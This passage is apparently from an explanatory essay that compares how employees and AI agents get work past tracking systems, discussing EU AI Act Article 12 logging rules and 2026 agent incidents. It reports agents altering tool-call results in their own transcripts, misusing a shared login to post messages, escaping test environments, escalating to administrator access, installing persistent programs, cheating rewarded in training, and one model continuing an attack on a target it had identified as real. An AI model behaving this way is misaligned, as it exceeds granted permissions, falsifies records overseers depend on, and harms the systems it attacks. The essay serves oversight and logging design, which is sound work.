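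A company can find some unapproved AI use by comparing its list of approved tools with its network traffic or expense claims. Neither would reveal an employee who photographs a contract with a personal phone and asks a chatbot to summarise it at home, although the chatbot's provider has a record of the exchange. Blocking a website may only move the work somewhere harder to see, as happened when the hospital doctors switched from USB sticks to e-mail. Offering a good approved tool would remove one reason to use others, but it wouldn't stop employees from wanting to pass off a machine's work as their own.

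### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants, but an agent is not high-risk merely because it can act. A 2026 amendment postponed this requirement to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

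The logs must record events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and that help its provider and users to monitor it. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Other articles generally require companies to keep logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough for the reviews in July and August.

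The article does not specify whether a recruitment agent's log must include every tool call or the attempts that failed. It also does not require an independent party to keep a second copy, or anyone to test the log for missing entries. Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. For now, a company could apparently comply with a log written entirely by the agent's own harness, even though the tests of agent records showed that such a log is not enough to prove that nothing is missing.

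Article 12 would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents even if it had been in force, because both involved internal tests and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. That exemption makes sense for a model that stays in a laboratory, but the agents in both incidents got outside their test environments.

### People and agents, route by route

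Agents have used, or tried to use, all four of the routes by which people get work past a tracking system.

| Route | A person | An AI agent in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Going where the system does not reach | Ships a pallet from a yard with no scanner | Ran in research tests that chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover |
| Supplying the data | Types in a false arrival time | Altered the results of tool calls in its own transcript |
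| Using a permission | Marks a routine dose as urgent | Used the login it had for installing software to post messages |
| Producing the right record without the act | Scans copied codes in an office | Tried to stage an honest solution to a task, apparently without success |

On the first route, agents should be easier to control than people. A driver can leave through the unconnected yard without asking anyone, but an agent has to call its model before each new step, and the company that serves the model can record every call in one place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies an old security principle called complete mediation, under which software checks every attempted access when it happens instead of granting broad permission at the start. No employer could check a nurse's every movement this way, but checking agents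 is feasible. Even so, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace, limit and challenge an agent's actions from start to finish.

A record of model calls would still miss some activity. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents installed a program that kept running on the company's computers and carried out commands without calling a model itself. An employee who runs a freely available model on a personal laptop also leaves no central record.

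When people supply their own data, the problem is usually what they type. An agent's log should be more reliable because software writes it, but that software may run on a computer the agent can change. The 96 altered transcripts show that this is a practical concern. An outside ledger like the one in the earlier tests could reduce the risk.

Permissions caused trouble in two ways. Agents posted messages with a shared login that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. OpenAI had also run the test without its usual safeguards. It had a good reason, which was to find out what the models could do, but the exempt models were highly capable and their task was to break into software. As with the untracked shipments in the earlier example, the risk was probably concentrated in the exempt group.

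The agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A daily comparison of two lists was fast enough to expose the gap at Toamasina's port, but a daily check here could have come after the damage was done. Agents also share tricks faster than people do. More than 50 had found the message board within a few hours of its first message, whereas the interns in Alter's example passed their list of workarounds from one intake to the next.

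The causes look more familiar. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, and some of these were probably impossible. Yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This fits Alter's account, in which a workaround starts with an obstacle. Harder tasks also kept agents working longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of impossibility. Removing broken tasks from a test would still be a cheap precaution.

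OpenAI found that training had also rewarded some agents for answers they got by cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. The closest human parallel is the hospitals that coded more strokes as severe when the severe code paid better. Threats of punishment have no obvious equivalent for agents, which have no wages or jobs to lose. Developers can change what they reward in training, but only for cheating they detect.

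Restraint may also vary between models. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest model kept attacking after its reasoning had identified the target as real. A second model's reasoning considered that possibility but concluded that the model was still in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. The incidents involved only three models, each in a different exercise, so they don't establish a trend, as Anthropic largely acknowledges.

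Comparing people and agents can also obscure who bypassed the check. If a client's confidential file turns up on a public website, an agent may have uploaded it while working on something else. The company would then need tighter limits on what the agent can access and a recorder the agent can't control. If managers had turned off logging to save money, the company may never find out whether the agent did it, and the fault lies with those managers. Or an employee may have pasted the file into an unapproved tool at home. The company's agent logs could then be complete and accurate but contain no trace of the file.
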